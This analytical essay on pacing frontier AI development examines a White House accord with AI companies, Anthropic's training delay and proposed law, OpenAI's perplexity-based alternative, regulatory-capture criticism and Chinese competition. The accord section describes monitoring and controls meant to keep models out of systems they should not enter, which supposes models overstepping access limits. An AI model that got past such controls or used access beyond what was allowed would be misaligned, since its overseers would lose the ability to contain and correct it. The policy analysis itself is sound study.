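### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the consumers filed their suit, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month, and the accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

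As Gan describes it, the companies promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and a law firm he cites thought this might itself raise antitrust concerns. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies needn't publish the audit results.

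The government gave the companies dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

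Because all the signatories have the same deadlines, no company has to go first. Rivals can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor's findings may stay secret, so rivals may not learn whether the company's models are safe. A company that ignored the accord would save the cost of the controls and risk little except bad publicity. In the matrix, the accord slightly increases High Trust and hardly changes *c*, the reward for cutting corners while others are careful.

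### Anthropic's delay and its request for a law

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. By the time of the second essay, it had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that more than 100 employees were moving from capability work to safety and security, and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

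The company imposed a second limit on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on more capable successors, except for safety work. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one did, the company loses about 3 days of progress by waiting. If the new model doubles the speed, it loses 14 days. The rule therefore delays the company little now, but the temptation to break it will grow as AI becomes better at building AI, which is when the rule matters most.

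Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic believed that the company had delayed something. The prospectus made the delay a more credible signal to rivals than the essay alone could have.

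There was no sign that investors punished Anthropic for the delay, although a careful company expects to suffer for acting alone. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes on the same day, which forced some funds to buy it.

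In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he still believed in the race to the top. He said he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in it. But he also wanted Congress to make rules for everyone. He called for risk assessments before training, internal use and release, compulsory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor, and power for a regulator to block dangerous models.

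If a law required the waiting period, companies could comply without making an agreement with each other. The Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together for legislation since 1961. A fine for breaking the waiting period would reduce both *c* and *d*, so Alder would no longer need much confidence in Birch. But Congress would have to pass the law, and a regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research inside each company.

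In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported the principles but doubted that they would have much force, because a company could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much. He thought Anthropic had already shown this by writing a safety framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it uses itself.

### OpenAI's alternative

A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement called "Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future". They wrote that a more careful company would lose to competitors who ignored the risks unless the whole industry agreed on common rules, which is the same argument OpenAI made in 2019. The table compares their proposal with Amodei's, using UA.News' account of both and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

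| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What they would limit | Training or release of models above set levels of ability, and the use of new models to build their successors | How far AI may surpass human intelligence, raised in steps |
| Condition for going further | Safeguards that match the model's abilities | Proof that the company has protected itself against the risks of the next step, starting with whether people can monitor the model |
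| Measure | Thresholds chosen by a regulator | Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text |
| Enforcement | Federal agency with power to block models | Not explained |

OpenAI's proposal has two difficulties that Amodei's avoids. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so a rival couldn't simply compare OpenAI's score with its own. And if no government imposed the limit, the companies would have to agree among themselves how good their products may become, which seems especially likely to raise antitrust concerns.

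Amodei's proposal is more specific but would require much more from Congress. OpenAI's leaders could adopt their own scheme immediately, and rivals would learn a lot from seeing whether OpenAI delayed a model because of it.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics have long suspected that companies like Anthropic want rules to protect themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules for their own benefit. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle licensing offices known for slow bureaucracy. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar charge. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a French-led video start-up, argued that only rich laboratories could afford the lawyers, so they would end up writing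 the rules and shutting others out.

Others have accepted the need for caution but not the companies' role in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure was making AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and offered to explain how companies could hold safety talks without one.

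These critics have a point about who benefits. If every company slows down by the same amount, the company in front stays there. A company can sincerely fear AI and still gain from a rule that preserves its lead, so evidence of sincerity doesn't answer their criticism.

One reply is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules, as Kahn (2026) observed in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry.

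It is better to judge a proposal by its details than by its author's motives. Amodei's waiting period would most burden companies that already use AI heavily in research, including Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking easy protection would ask for the opposite. But someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in October, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise how the bill treated state laws. Sceptics can fairly say that public attention led to some of these concessions.

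The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against an exemption that lets a few companies set the pace among themselves than against a law that applies to all of them, provided that the regulator doesn't depend on them for its expertise. Le Pogam thought Amodei had paid too little attention to that risk.

### Developers outside the United States

An agreement among American companies would leave out developers in China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. The extra year or two he hoped for in September would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

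He wants to slow Chinese developers by other means: restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones if they depend on copying American models, but not if they can advance on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly on the question of whether China would push far beyond the current frontier.

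The export controls make the third step of Amodei's plan harder, because he wants to reach agreement with China on safety while denying it the chips it needs to compete. Alberto reported that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his first essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A Chinese company that believed this would see an invitation to slow down as a trick, so its *p* would be close to zero whatever American companies did among themselves.

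An American law could reach foreign developers only through their business in the United States, and an antitrust waiver would not bring them into an agreement. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would resemble the sharing of information about cyber threats that American officials approved in 2014, and it would not limit how fast either country's developers go.
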